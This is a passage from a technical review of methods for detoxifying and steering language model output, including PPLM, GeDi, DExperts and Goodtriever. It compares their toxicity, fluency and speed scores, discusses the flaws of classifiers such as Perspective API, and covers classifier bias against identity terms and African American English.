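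Using a different classifier for steering than for testing only partly solves the problem. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered their model's output with a separate BERT-based classifier, but they had trained it on Civil Comments, another dataset from Jigsaw's researchers. Human ratings are a more independent check.

### Comparing scores with human ratings

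Welbl and colleagues tested eight versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. One was unmodified, and the others used one or more of three detoxification methods. The first method removed training documents that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold, which was 0.05 at its strictest. The second generated up to four texts per prompt and returned the first that the BERT classifier rated safe, or the least toxic of the four if none passed. The third was PPLM.

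They collected human ratings for 300 continuations from each version. Random samples would have contained few continuations with high classifier scores, so they took 15 percent from the highest quarter of the scale and 15 percent from the next, then reweighted the results to correct for this oversampling. A quarter of the prompts were toxic. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unclear, judging only the text added to the prompt.

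The raters confirmed that detoxification worked on average. Versions with lower average Perspective API scores generally also had lower human toxicity ratings. But after strong detoxification, the raters disagreed with the classifier about the highest-scoring texts, judging most continuations with scores above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

One such text described a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and scored 0.90. Another advertised double-bass lessons that included spiccato, a bowing technique, and scored 0.95. Both words begin with the letters of an ethnic slur, which probably explains the scores. Mentions of identity groups caused many other false alarms.

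We should expect some false alarms when toxic text becomes rare, as the example with Bayes' rule shows. Detoxification removes a larger fraction of the truly toxic texts than of the harmless texts the classifier misjudges, so misjudged texts make up a larger share of those with high scores.

Welbl and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the human ratings and each classifier's scores. A correlation of 1 means that people and the classifier ranked the texts in the same order, and 0 means no relationship between the rankings.

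| Version of the model | Perspective API | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Filtered training data (0.05) | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Filtered output | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Agreement with Perspective API was weakest with both filters and no PPLM, but it did not fall steadily as detoxification became stronger. When PPLM was added to both filters, the correlation was as high as for the unmodified model. However, this version produced only three texts in the highest quarter of the scale, so its results give almost no information about high scores.

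The human ratings have limits too. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The instructions did not make clear how to judge sarcasm, quotations of abuse and neutral reports of violent crime. At some point, 62 percent of the raters reported that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language.

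Some of the classifier's errors come from the 20-token limit, which can cut a word short, so that "assistant" becomes "ass", and often leaves too little context to judge. For the human study, Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences at the end. Agreement between people and Perspective API tended to be higher for longer texts.

The test can therefore detect large reductions in toxicity, but small differences between methods that already score low may reflect only how often the classifier wrongly flags each method's text as toxic. Welbl and colleagues reduced the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01 and question whether improvements at such low levels are still meaningful.

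### The end of Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

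They conclude that the closure of Perspective API makes benchmarks based on it permanently irreproducible, because nobody will be able to recompute or check the scores. Researchers also won't be able to score new models with the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which record how the classifier behaved but don't cover new text.

Open classifiers are one alternative. Researchers can keep a copy of the model, so the scores don't change unless they update it. Detoxify, the most widely used, is trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

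Language models can also judge toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that check text against a written policy, which lets researchers state what they mean by toxic. The results then depend on the policy's wording, and studies that use different policies are no easier to compare than studies that use different versions of Perspective API. OpenAI's moderation service is free but, like Perspective API, runs on a model that its provider can change.

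There is little evidence about how well these alternatives agree with people on text written by language models. The BERT classifier in the study by Welbl and colleagues was trained on data similar to Detoxify's, and it agreed with the raters better than Perspective API did for seven of the eight versions. Its correlations were still only 0.43 to 0.62. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on a different task, detecting hate speech in real online posts, in which Perspective API performed very poorly but still beat academic classifiers.

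They recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should publish its settings and instructions.

Researchers can still score older methods with a new classifier if the generated texts are available. Liu and colleagues released the texts from DExperts and the methods they compared it with, so Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore GeDi and PPLM. If only the scores were published, researchers have to rerun the old method to compare it with a new one on the same scale.

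## How much each method reduced toxicity, and what it cost in fluency

The PPLM and GeDi papers each tested detoxification on their own choice of prompts and had people judge the results. In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared both methods with DExperts on a single set of prompts, and PPLM did far worse than in its original test.

### PPLM on trigger strings and identity words

Dathathri and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the single words "Asians", "Jews" and "Blacks", and with adversarial triggers, which are strings of mostly meaningless tokens that a search program has found to make GPT-2 write racist text. Four volunteers labelled 50 passages per prompt as toxic or not, both for plain GPT-2 and for GPT-2 with PPLM.

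| Prompt | Toxic, GPT-2 | Toxic, PPLM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten triggers combined | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) | < 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |

PPLM clearly reduced toxicity for the triggers. Each of the ten led to toxic text at least 48 percent of the time without PPLM and at most 12 percent with it. For the three identity words, none of the changes was significant at the 0.05 level, and one of the rates rose. Across all three words, 15 of 150 passages were toxic without PPLM and 10 of 150 with it, a drop that would occur by chance about one time in seven. The paper concludes that PPLM works well on both kinds of prompt, but its data support this only for the triggers.

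Triggers are also an unusual target because the search tunes each string to the unmodified GPT-2. Almost any change to the activations might weaken a trigger, even one that doesn't point away from toxicity. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have been useful. The paper gives no fluency ratings for these passages, so it is unknown how the reduction affected fluency.

### GeDi's human ratings

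Krause and colleagues took prompts from the openings of toxic comments in a Jigsaw dataset. They kept openings for which a separate classifier's prediction was uncertain, because these were likely to lead to an aggressive continuation without being openly toxic. Annotators rated 100 continuations per model for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4.

Unsteered GPT2-XL scored 1.45 for toxicity and 3.23 for quality. With GeDi, toxicity fell to 1.17 and quality rose to 3.44. The lowest possible toxicity score is 1, so GeDi achieved about 60 percent of the possible reduction.

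A guiding model trained without the discriminative loss did about as well on toxicity, at 1.13, but scored only 3.25 for quality. In this test, the discriminative loss seems to have improved quality more than it reduced toxicity, although with 100 texts per model, differences this small could be noise.

Because Krause and colleagues always picked the most probable token, these ratings reveal little about the occasional toxic text that random sampling produces.

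### The comparison on 10,000 prompts

Liu and colleagues tested all the methods with GPT-2 Large as the base model and 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They generated 25 continuations per prompt using nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 randomly chosen prompts because it was so slow. For DExperts, they set the control strength α to 2.0.

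| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.6 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 |
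| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most, and with large experts it added only about 7 points of perplexity. Further pretraining had a similar perplexity but left the toxicity probability nearly three times as high as DExperts did. GeDi more than halved the toxicity probability, but its perplexity was more than twice that of unsteered GPT-2, which seems inconsistent with the good quality ratings in GeDi's own test. The switch from choosing the most probable token to random sampling may explain much of the difference, as in the sentiment experiments.

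These toxicity probabilities imply, by the previous section's formula, that at least 2.9 percent of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, compared with at least 1.0 percent for GeDi and at least 0.55 percent for DExperts with large experts.

Liu and colleagues also tested partial versions of DExperts. A model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and used alone was barely less toxic than GPT-2. Subtracting a toxic model, the anti-expert, from GPT-2 reduced toxicity much more and needs no examples of non-toxic text. However, it raised perplexity to 52.0 and made the text more repetitive, with 73 percent of word triples distinct compared with 85 percent for GPT-2. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weaker contrast between the base model and the anti-expert.

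### Why PPLM barely changed the score

PPLM has a third result, which lies between the other two. When Gehman and colleagues introduced RealToxicityPrompts in 2020, PPLM had the lowest toxicity of all the methods they tried. The three experiments used different settings:

| | Triggers | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model for PPLM | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
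| Step size | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Sampling with PPLM | top-k, k = 10 | top-k, k = 10 | nucleus, 0.9 |
| Sampling without PPLM | top-k, k = 10 | nucleus, 0.9 | nucleus, 0.9 |
| Texts per prompt with PPLM | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Toxicity without and with PPLM | 63.6% and 4.6% of texts | 0.48 and 0.17 | 0.520 and 0.518 |

The smaller number of continuations explains only part of the 2020 result. A toxicity probability of 0.17 over 10 continuations corresponds to at most 0.37 over 25, still well below 0.518.

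Weak steering probably did not cause the poor result in 2021. Liu and colleagues used steps ten times as large as those in the earlier tests, and perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6, so the updates were clearly changing the text. The steps may have been too large to follow the gradient accurately. Liu and colleagues tried five step sizes, from 0.02 to 0.40, but on only 20 prompts, too few to measure a modest change in toxicity reliably.

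PPLM's reranking step can't explain the contrast either, because the trigger experiment did not use it. Reranking might have improved the benchmark result, but the PPLM paper does not test it on toxicity.

The benchmark measure counts only whether any of 25 continuations is toxic, but it would still have shown a substantial improvement from PPLM. Suppose PPLM had made each continuation a third less likely to be toxic, roughly the change in the combined results for identity words. The toxicity probability would have fallen from 0.52 to about 0.39 if all prompts were alike, and to about 0.45 in the previous section's example, where half of the prompts are much riskier than the rest. Both drops are larger than the margin of error, which is about 0.03 with 1,000 prompts.

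The difference in sampling method fits the results better. After a harmless prompt, a rude word will often rank below the ten most probable tokens, so top-k sampling with k = 10 excludes it. The 2020 comparison applied this restriction to PPLM but not to the unsteered model. When Liu and colleagues used the same nucleus sampling for both, PPLM's advantage disappeared. Neither study tested unsteered GPT-2 with k = 10 on these prompts, so they don't show how much of the 2020 reduction came from the restriction.

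Differences in sampling can't explain the trigger result, because both sides used k = 10 in that comparison. The simplest explanation is that PPLM disrupts triggers but does little for ordinary prompts, and that its good score in 2020 came largely from narrower sampling and fewer attempts. Another possibility is that PPLM's classifier, which Liu and colleagues had to retrain for GPT-2 Large, worked less well on the larger model.

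### What human raters noticed

Liu and colleagues also had people compare continuations for 120 of the prompts. For each prompt, they paired two DExperts continuations with two from each of GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and the further-pretrained model, for a total of 960 pairs. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie.

Raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than any of the four alternatives. Its margin over unsteered GPT-2 was 10 percent, and raters found the two equally fluent despite their 7-point difference in perplexity.

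The 10 percent margin isn't directly comparable to the fourfold drop in toxicity probability, because the raters saw individual continuations, while toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25. Only a few percent of GPT-2's continuations cross the toxicity threshold, so most pairs contained no toxic text. The raters must also have been responding to milder differences below the threshold.

### GPT-3 and small training sets

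DExperts needs only the base model's output, so Liu and colleagues could apply it to Ada, a small version of GPT-3 available through OpenAI's API. The API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. For those tokens, they added the expert's logits and subtracted the anti-expert's, then sampled from the result. The toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, slightly lower than with GPT-2. They did not report perplexity for this test.

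The DExperts experiments also varied the amount of text used to train the expert and anti-expert, from 40,960 tokens to 10.24 million. The smallest set amounts to about 650 comments, less than 0.4 percent of the toxic comments available, and training on it took about three minutes. Even the models trained on this set reduced average maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level, and larger sets reduced it further. A website with its own definition of unacceptable language could therefore plausibly collect enough examples by hand.

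### Toxicity against fluency as control strength rises

The DExperts figures are for α = 2.0. Liu and colleagues chose this setting after testing values from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 prompts and finding that as α increased, toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly.

The DExperts formula suggests why stronger control brings smaller and smaller gains. If the anti-expert gives an insult ten times the probability that the expert does, DExperts multiplies the insult's probability by 0.1 at α = 1 and by 0.01 at α = 2, before rescaling. Raising α from 0 to 1 removes 90 percent of the insult's original probability, and raising it from 1 to 2 removes only another 9 percent.

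The effect on harmless words doesn't level off in this way. If the expert happens to assign a neutral word 1.5 times the probability that the anti-expert does, DExperts multiplies the word's probability by 1.5 at α = 1 and by 2.25 at α = 2. Small accidental differences between the two models therefore distort the text more as α rises.

GeDi and PPLM also have such curves, but the comparison includes only one point from each. A smaller ω would probably have lowered GeDi's perplexity and raised its toxicity. The table therefore supports the ranking at these settings, but not at every level of fluency.

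### Simpler ways to reduce toxicity

Gehman and colleagues tested several simpler methods on the smallest GPT-2. One was a blocklist, which sets the probability of completing any listed swear word or slur to zero. Vocabulary shifting is a softer version that learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic text and adjusts its logit by a fixed amount, whatever the context. For a third method, they trained GPT-2 on documents labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic", then put the non-toxic label before each prompt.

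| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Non-toxic label | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Blocklist | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The blocklist reduced toxicity only slightly, so much of what the classifier flags evidently doesn't depend on the listed words. Vocabulary shifting, like DExperts, adds a correction to the logits, but its correction ignores the prefix. That may explain why it reduced toxicity much less than DExperts did.

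Further pretraining was far more effective, though it changes the model's weights. It did little harm to general language ability, since perplexity on held-out web text rose only from 18.0 to 18.6. These figures measure how well the model predicts existing text, so they are not comparable with the perplexity of generated text. In the DExperts comparison, which used a larger GPT-2, the same approach left a toxicity probability of 0.360. Both studies trained on the least toxic 2 percent of documents, and neither explains why their results differ.

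The DExperts comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, rejection sampling with a toxicity classifier. If 2.9 percent of continuations are toxic and the classifier catches four out of five, about 0.6 percent of the continuations that pass are toxic. Over 25 continuations, this gives a toxicity probability of about 0.14, close to that of DExperts. The continuations that pass are ordinary GPT-2 output, so fluency barely changes.

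This estimate assumes that all prompts are equally likely to lead to toxic text. Filtering becomes slower and less reliable when a prompt makes most continuations toxic. It also requires the program to finish each text before showing any of it. For harmless prompts, though, a more complicated method should have to perform better than a filter.

Self-debiasing (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) needs no classifier or additional training. It runs the base model a second time, adding a sentence before the prompt that describes the text as, for example, rude or hateful. It then lowers the probability of the tokens that this sentence made more likely. The base model serves as its own anti-expert, so the method depends on how well the model responds to the description.

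### Goodtriever and the rescored comparison

Pozzobon and colleagues had found that Perspective API's scores had changed, so anyone repeating the comparison two years later had to score the old texts again. The same group did this when it introduced *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023), which replaced the expert and anti-expert with two searchable collections of comments, one toxic and one non-toxic.

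For every word in a collection, the program stores a vector representing the text before it, along with the word itself. During generation, it finds the stored contexts closest to the current prefix, up to 1,024 in each collection, and turns the words that followed them into a distribution:

p(w | prefix) ∝ Σ exp(−dᵢ / T), summed over the retrieved contexts that were followed by w

Here dᵢ is the distance between a stored context and the current one, and a higher temperature T makes the distribution flatter. Goodtriever then combines the two distributions with the base model using the DExperts formula. A user can cover a new kind of abuse by adding examples to the toxic collection, without training a model.

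The table compares the 2021 scores with those from the newer version of Perspective API. Both columns use the same 10,000 prompts, except for PPLM, which has a smaller sample. Pozzobon and colleagues reran DExperts and rescored the original texts from PPLM, GeDi and further pretraining.

| Method | Toxicity probability, 2021 | Toxicity probability, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.25 |
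| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.24 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.06 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.02 |
| Goodtriever | – | 0.04 |

The methods ranked in the same order under the new scores, and PPLM again made almost no difference, so a quirk of the 2021 classifier does not explain PPLM's poor result. But the size of the reductions changed a great deal. Further pretraining, for example, lowered toxicity probability by 31 percent under the old scores and 64 percent under the new ones. A claim such as "DExperts reduces toxicity fourfold" therefore holds only for one version of the scorer.

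Goodtriever roughly matched DExperts on toxicity, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.22 compared with 0.21. Its perplexity was 27.1, compared with 24.7 for GPT-2. Its fluency depended heavily on the non-toxic contexts it retrieved. When it retrieved 1,024 toxic contexts but only one non-toxic context, perplexity rose to about 2,000, compared with about 30 when it retrieved 1,024 of each.

In an experiment that bears on all of these results, Pozzobon and colleagues built two small pairs of collections from Jigsaw's comments, one labelled by humans and the other by Perspective API. The collections were similar in size, and perplexity was almost the same. Average maximum toxicity was 0.22 with the human labels and 0.18 with Perspective API's. The second version used labels from the same classifier that scored its output, so at least some of its lower score probably reflects a closer match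 to the classifier's judgements rather than less toxic text.

The results also depended on the base model. Goodtriever reduced the toxicity probability of Pythia, a family of open models, from 0.25 to 0.03 at 1 billion parameters and to 0.04 at 6.9 billion. Toxicity stayed higher on OPT, Meta's open models, falling from 0.38 to 0.20 at 1.3 billion parameters and from 0.39 to 0.16 at 6.7 billion, even after Pozzobon and colleagues adjusted the settings. With the smallest GPT-2, perplexity fell from 57.2 to 33.0 instead of rising.

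The 2025 toxicity scores for TRACE can't simply be added to this comparison, since Perspective API may have changed again in the meantime.

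## Comparing the methods on equal terms: control, fluency and speed

Scores for sentiment and topic control are hard to compare across papers because most papers use their own prompts, whereas detoxification papers share a set. For example, Krause and colleagues tested GeDi on the openings of book chapters and always took the most probable token, while Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on sentences from web pages with nucleus sampling.

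Even an unsteered model's score depends on how the test is set up. PPLM's human judges found the requested sentiment in 19.3 percent of GPT-2's texts, because many were neither positive nor negative. The classifier in the DExperts tests labelled every text as one or the other, so GPT-2 scored 50 percent on neutral prompts. A steered model that scored 75 percent would therefore show a gain over GPT-2 of about 56 points in the PPLM test but 25 in the DExperts test.

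The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. When Lorandi and Belz used BOLT to generate texts meant to contain four keywords, 99.0 percent contained at least one, but only 26.7 percent contained all four.

### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Lorandi and Belz reran 12 systems, which makes the scores easier to compare. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2023 and found 44 that introduced a way to control sentiment, topic or keywords. Only 10 of those papers came with both code and trained models. Lorandi and Belz dropped two because the topics didn't match, then added two well-known methods from elsewhere and two chat models controlled by prompting. The comparison doesn't include FUDGE.

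The four prompt sets are 35 prompts from the PPLM experiments, 5,000 neutral web prompts from the DExperts experiments, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. Each system ran with three random seeds. The averages weight each set by its size, so the web prompts make up 69 percent of each average.

The table gives the average control scores, along with the time and memory each system used. The times are for sentiment control, and a dash means the study didn't test that combination.

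| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Seconds per text | Maximum tokens | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.35 | 50 | 6.6 |
| DisCup | 91.5% | – | 0.50 | 20 | 5.0 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 2.84 | 100 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, prompted | 90.7% | 55.6% | 1.91 | 100 | 137.9 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, prompted | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1.37 | 100 | 83.6 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 37.42 | 50 | 1.5 |
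| BOLT | 63.6% | – | 22.80 | 50 | 3.7 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% | 14.69 | 50 | 3.0 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – | 0.19 | 20 | 9.2 |

Prior CTG and DisCup, the top two for sentiment, use vectors trained in advance and placed before the prompt, so they need little extra computation for each token.

The comparison is fairer than one based on scores from separate papers, but the conditions were not fully equal. Lorandi and Belz kept each method's published settings, so GeDi generated up to 100 tokens and DExperts 20, and a longer text gives a classifier more evidence. The base models also ranged from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 XL.

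The choice of classifier affected the ranking too. GeDi's sentiment score ranged from 81.0 to 97.6 percent across the three classifiers. GeDi ranks third if the three scores are averaged, but first, at 97.4 percent, under a majority vote of the classifiers.

### Why DExperts scored 50 percent

For six of the systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the original papers on the same prompts.

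| Method | Attribute | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The rerun gave a lower score in five of the eight cases, and the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31. The paper concludes that published claims may substantially misrepresent what these systems can do.

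The largest gap is for DExperts, and it probably has a simpler cause. The paper's appendix lists the control strength for DExperts as α = 0.0, whereas Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative. At α = 0, the expert and anti-expert have no effect, so the text comes from unsteered GPT-2.

The scores fit this explanation. Suppose a classifier labels 60 percent of an unsteered model's texts positive. The model then succeeds 60 percent of the time when the target is positive and 40 percent when it is negative, which averages to 50. The average is 50 for any prompts and any classifier, however biased. The three classifiers gave DExperts 50.5, 50.3 and 50.4 percent, although their scores for GeDi differed by more than 16 points. Even weak steering would normally have raised the scores above 50.

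This is an inference, and Lorandi and Belz don't discuss the zero. The appendix may also contain mistakes. It lists three PPLM updates per token for sentiment and ten for topic, yet sentiment took about three times as long, which suggests the two entries are swapped. But a misprint in the appendix wouldn't explain why DExperts scored almost exactly 50 percent.

Other researchers have not had this trouble with DExperts. In *Don't Let It Fade*, Kim and Do (2025) compared several methods at the same size, 330 million parameters, on 15 of the PPLM prompts. DExperts reached 83.2 percent accuracy on sentiment, GeDi 79.9 and PPLM 42.6. *ReproHum #0927-3* repeated the human evaluation of DExperts' detoxified text, and the new raters rated the quality of the texts higher than the original raters had.

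Leaving out DExperts raises the correlation between old and new scores from 0.31 to about 0.74. With only seven pairs, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the original scores predicted the new ones better than the study's headline figure implies.

Some results still differ between tests. BOLT scored 15 points lower in the rerun, and CAT-PAW scored 27 points higher on topic control. PPLM scored 82.2 percent on its own prompts here and 42.6 percent in Kim and Do's test, so its results seem to depend heavily on the settings. An earlier rerun of other control methods, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024), also failed to match some of the original results and found errors in the original reporting.

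### What perplexity misses

Perplexity rewards predictable text, so a loop such as "war war war" lowers it, while a well-chosen but unusual word raises it.

Lorandi and Belz therefore also report the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which corrects for how common each word is:

SLOR(S) = (1/|S|) · [ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)]

Here |S| is the number of tokens in the text S, p_M(S) is the probability the scoring model assigns to S, and p_u(S) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without context. Higher scores are better.

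Suppose that after "She came by", the model gives "car" a probability of 0.02 and "tram" 0.0002, and that their probabilities without context are 0.0002 and 0.000002. Both words are 100 times as likely here as without context, so each adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the sum. Perplexity uses their negative log-probabilities, which are 3.9 for "car" and 8.5 for "tram", so the rarer word raises perplexity more even though it fits just as well.

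SLOR does not solve the problem of repetition, however. If a model is looping on the word "war" and assigns the next repeat a probability of 0.9, while the word's probability without context is 0.0003, that repeat adds ln 3,000, or about 8. Looping on a rare word can therefore score better than using it once in a sensible sentence. In the topic test, CTRL had the lowest perplexity (17.9) and the highest SLOR (15.0), but only 4.2 percent of its word pairs were distinct, compared with 61.9 percent for GeDi. Part of this difference comes from length, since CTRL could write up to 256 tokens and longer texts reuse more word pairs.

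For sentiment, perplexity and SLOR ranked the specialised methods almost identically, with a correlation of −0.98. The correlation is negative because lower perplexity is better, as is higher SLOR. Adding the prompted chat models weakened the correlation to −0.07. For topic, it was −0.86 without the chat models and −0.38 with them. The study also reports −1 for keywords without the chat models, but only two systems remained in that test, and two systems with different scores always give a correlation of 1 or −1.

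The chat models make such a difference because their perplexity was extremely high. Falcon's zero-shot texts, written from an instruction without examples, had an average perplexity of 1,911 on sentiment, compared with 98.9 for GeDi. Yet Falcon had the better SLOR, 12.7 against 11.5. Lorandi and Belz suggest that the scoring models may give poor scores to good but less common text.

Averaging may be another reason. Perplexity is an exponential, so one garbled text can dominate the mean. If 99 texts score 20 and one scores 200,000, the mean is about 2,020. SLOR is logarithmic, so one bad text affects its mean much less. The study has no human ratings, so we can't tell whether Falcon's texts were mostly good or occasionally terrible.

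### Time and memory

Krause and colleagues timed GeDi and PPLM, both on GPT2-XL, generating sequences of 256 tokens. The model took 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM, which made ten updates per token. A full sequence therefore takes about 15 seconds without steering, 24 seconds with GeDi and more than 13 minutes with PPLM.

Lorandi and Belz's timings show a similar gap, though they are harder to compare because the texts differ in length and the base models differ in size. If every text reached its maximum length, PPLM took about 0.75 seconds per token, GeDi about 0.03 and DExperts about 0.01. The suspected error in DExperts' control strength should not affect its speed much if the program still ran the base model, expert and anti-expert.

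Methods that revise whole texts were slow as well. BOLT took 22.8 seconds per text for sentiment and almost five minutes per text for keywords. The full keyword test would have taken more than ten days, so Lorandi and Belz ran it only on the 35 PPLM prompts.

PPLM used the least memory, at 1.5 GB, because its classifier is tiny and it steered a small model. GeDi's 9.4 GB includes separate guiding models for sentiment and topic, and using only one of them would save 1.5 GB. The prompted models used far more memory than GeDi but took less time per text. They ran on a different graphics card, so small differences in time mean little.

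### Steering compared with prompting

Lorandi and Belz's sentiment results don't fully support their conclusion that specialised methods consistently outperform general-purpose chat models. Llama 2, given only a one-line instruction, scored within two points of the best method and beat PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW.

The specialised methods did much better at topic control, but the prompts put the chat models at a disadvantage. For example, one prompt specified a "World" topic without explaining that this meant international news, as it does in the dataset used to train both GeDi and the classifiers.

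Adding examples to the prompt made the chat models worse, lowering Llama 2's sentiment score from 90.7 to 82.1 percent and Falcon's from 79.8 to 65.8 percent. The choice of examples may be the reason, because the ones used for the web and PPLM prompts expressed little feeling. The positive example was a factual sentence about the Moon's interior cooling and contracting, and the negative one described the size of a sail that a company planned to fly.

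*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion with chat models of the same generation. Human raters scored the texts from 1 to 10. With a simple request for positive text, Mistral Instruct scored 8.11 for positivity. The same model steered by FUDGE scored 7.49, and DExperts applied to the base version of Mistral scored 7.39. Texts written by one of the researchers scored 8.04. Prompting also did better on toxicity. The differences are modest, and each task had only 50 prompts with one text per prompt, but prompting outperformed the other methods across all the datasets and tasks.

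All of these chat models date from 2023. Most comparisons on later models test activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, rather than GeDi or DExperts. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that prompting worked better overall than steering on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Another model gave each answer a combined score out of 4 for how well it expressed the requested trait, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. For general sentiment goals, such as enthusiasm, Llama 3.1 scored 3.34 with a zero-shot prompt and 2.78 with the best steering method. For very specific goals, such as using the word "hooray", the scores were 2.69 and 0.78.

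The models in that study have 7 to 9 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, as with Llama 2, they need 14 to 18 GB of memory, so prompting no longer requires nearly 15 times as much as GeDi.

The newest results are more mixed. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation steering to imitate the effect of a prompt. This method compares well with prompting on personas and on AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, but prompting is still better for complex instructions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting gives the best results on AxBench, while the paper's steering method does better on emotion and personality for all three models tested. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prompting as a strong baseline that can offer a better balance between control and text quality.

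Prompting may be weaker when the target is a precise degree of sentiment. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) trained models with 149 and 395 million parameters to replace one sentence in a text with another whose sentiment matches a chosen point on a scale from −1 to 1. They report better control than much larger prompted models achieved, including Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o-mini. But the same word-based sentiment scorer labelled their training data and graded the results, so only their models had learned its scale. Their human evaluation compared the method with a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, not with any of the prompted models.

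## Effects on minority dialects and on text about identity groups

Detoxification can also suppress text that isn't toxic. Early toxicity classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man" and to many ordinary tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many African Americans use. A method that relies on such a classifier to steer away from toxic text will steer away from these sentences too.

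### From labels to steering

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem with identity words to the training data. In 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so nearly 60 percent of the comments containing the word were toxic. A classifier trained on few harmless uses can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

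A similar problem affects AAE. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a statistical tool to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, in two collections labelled by crowdworkers. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, a classifier trained on the first collection labelled 46.3 percent of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in White-aligned English, the variety the tool associates with white Americans. The real gap may be larger, because this test treats the crowdworkers' labels as correct.

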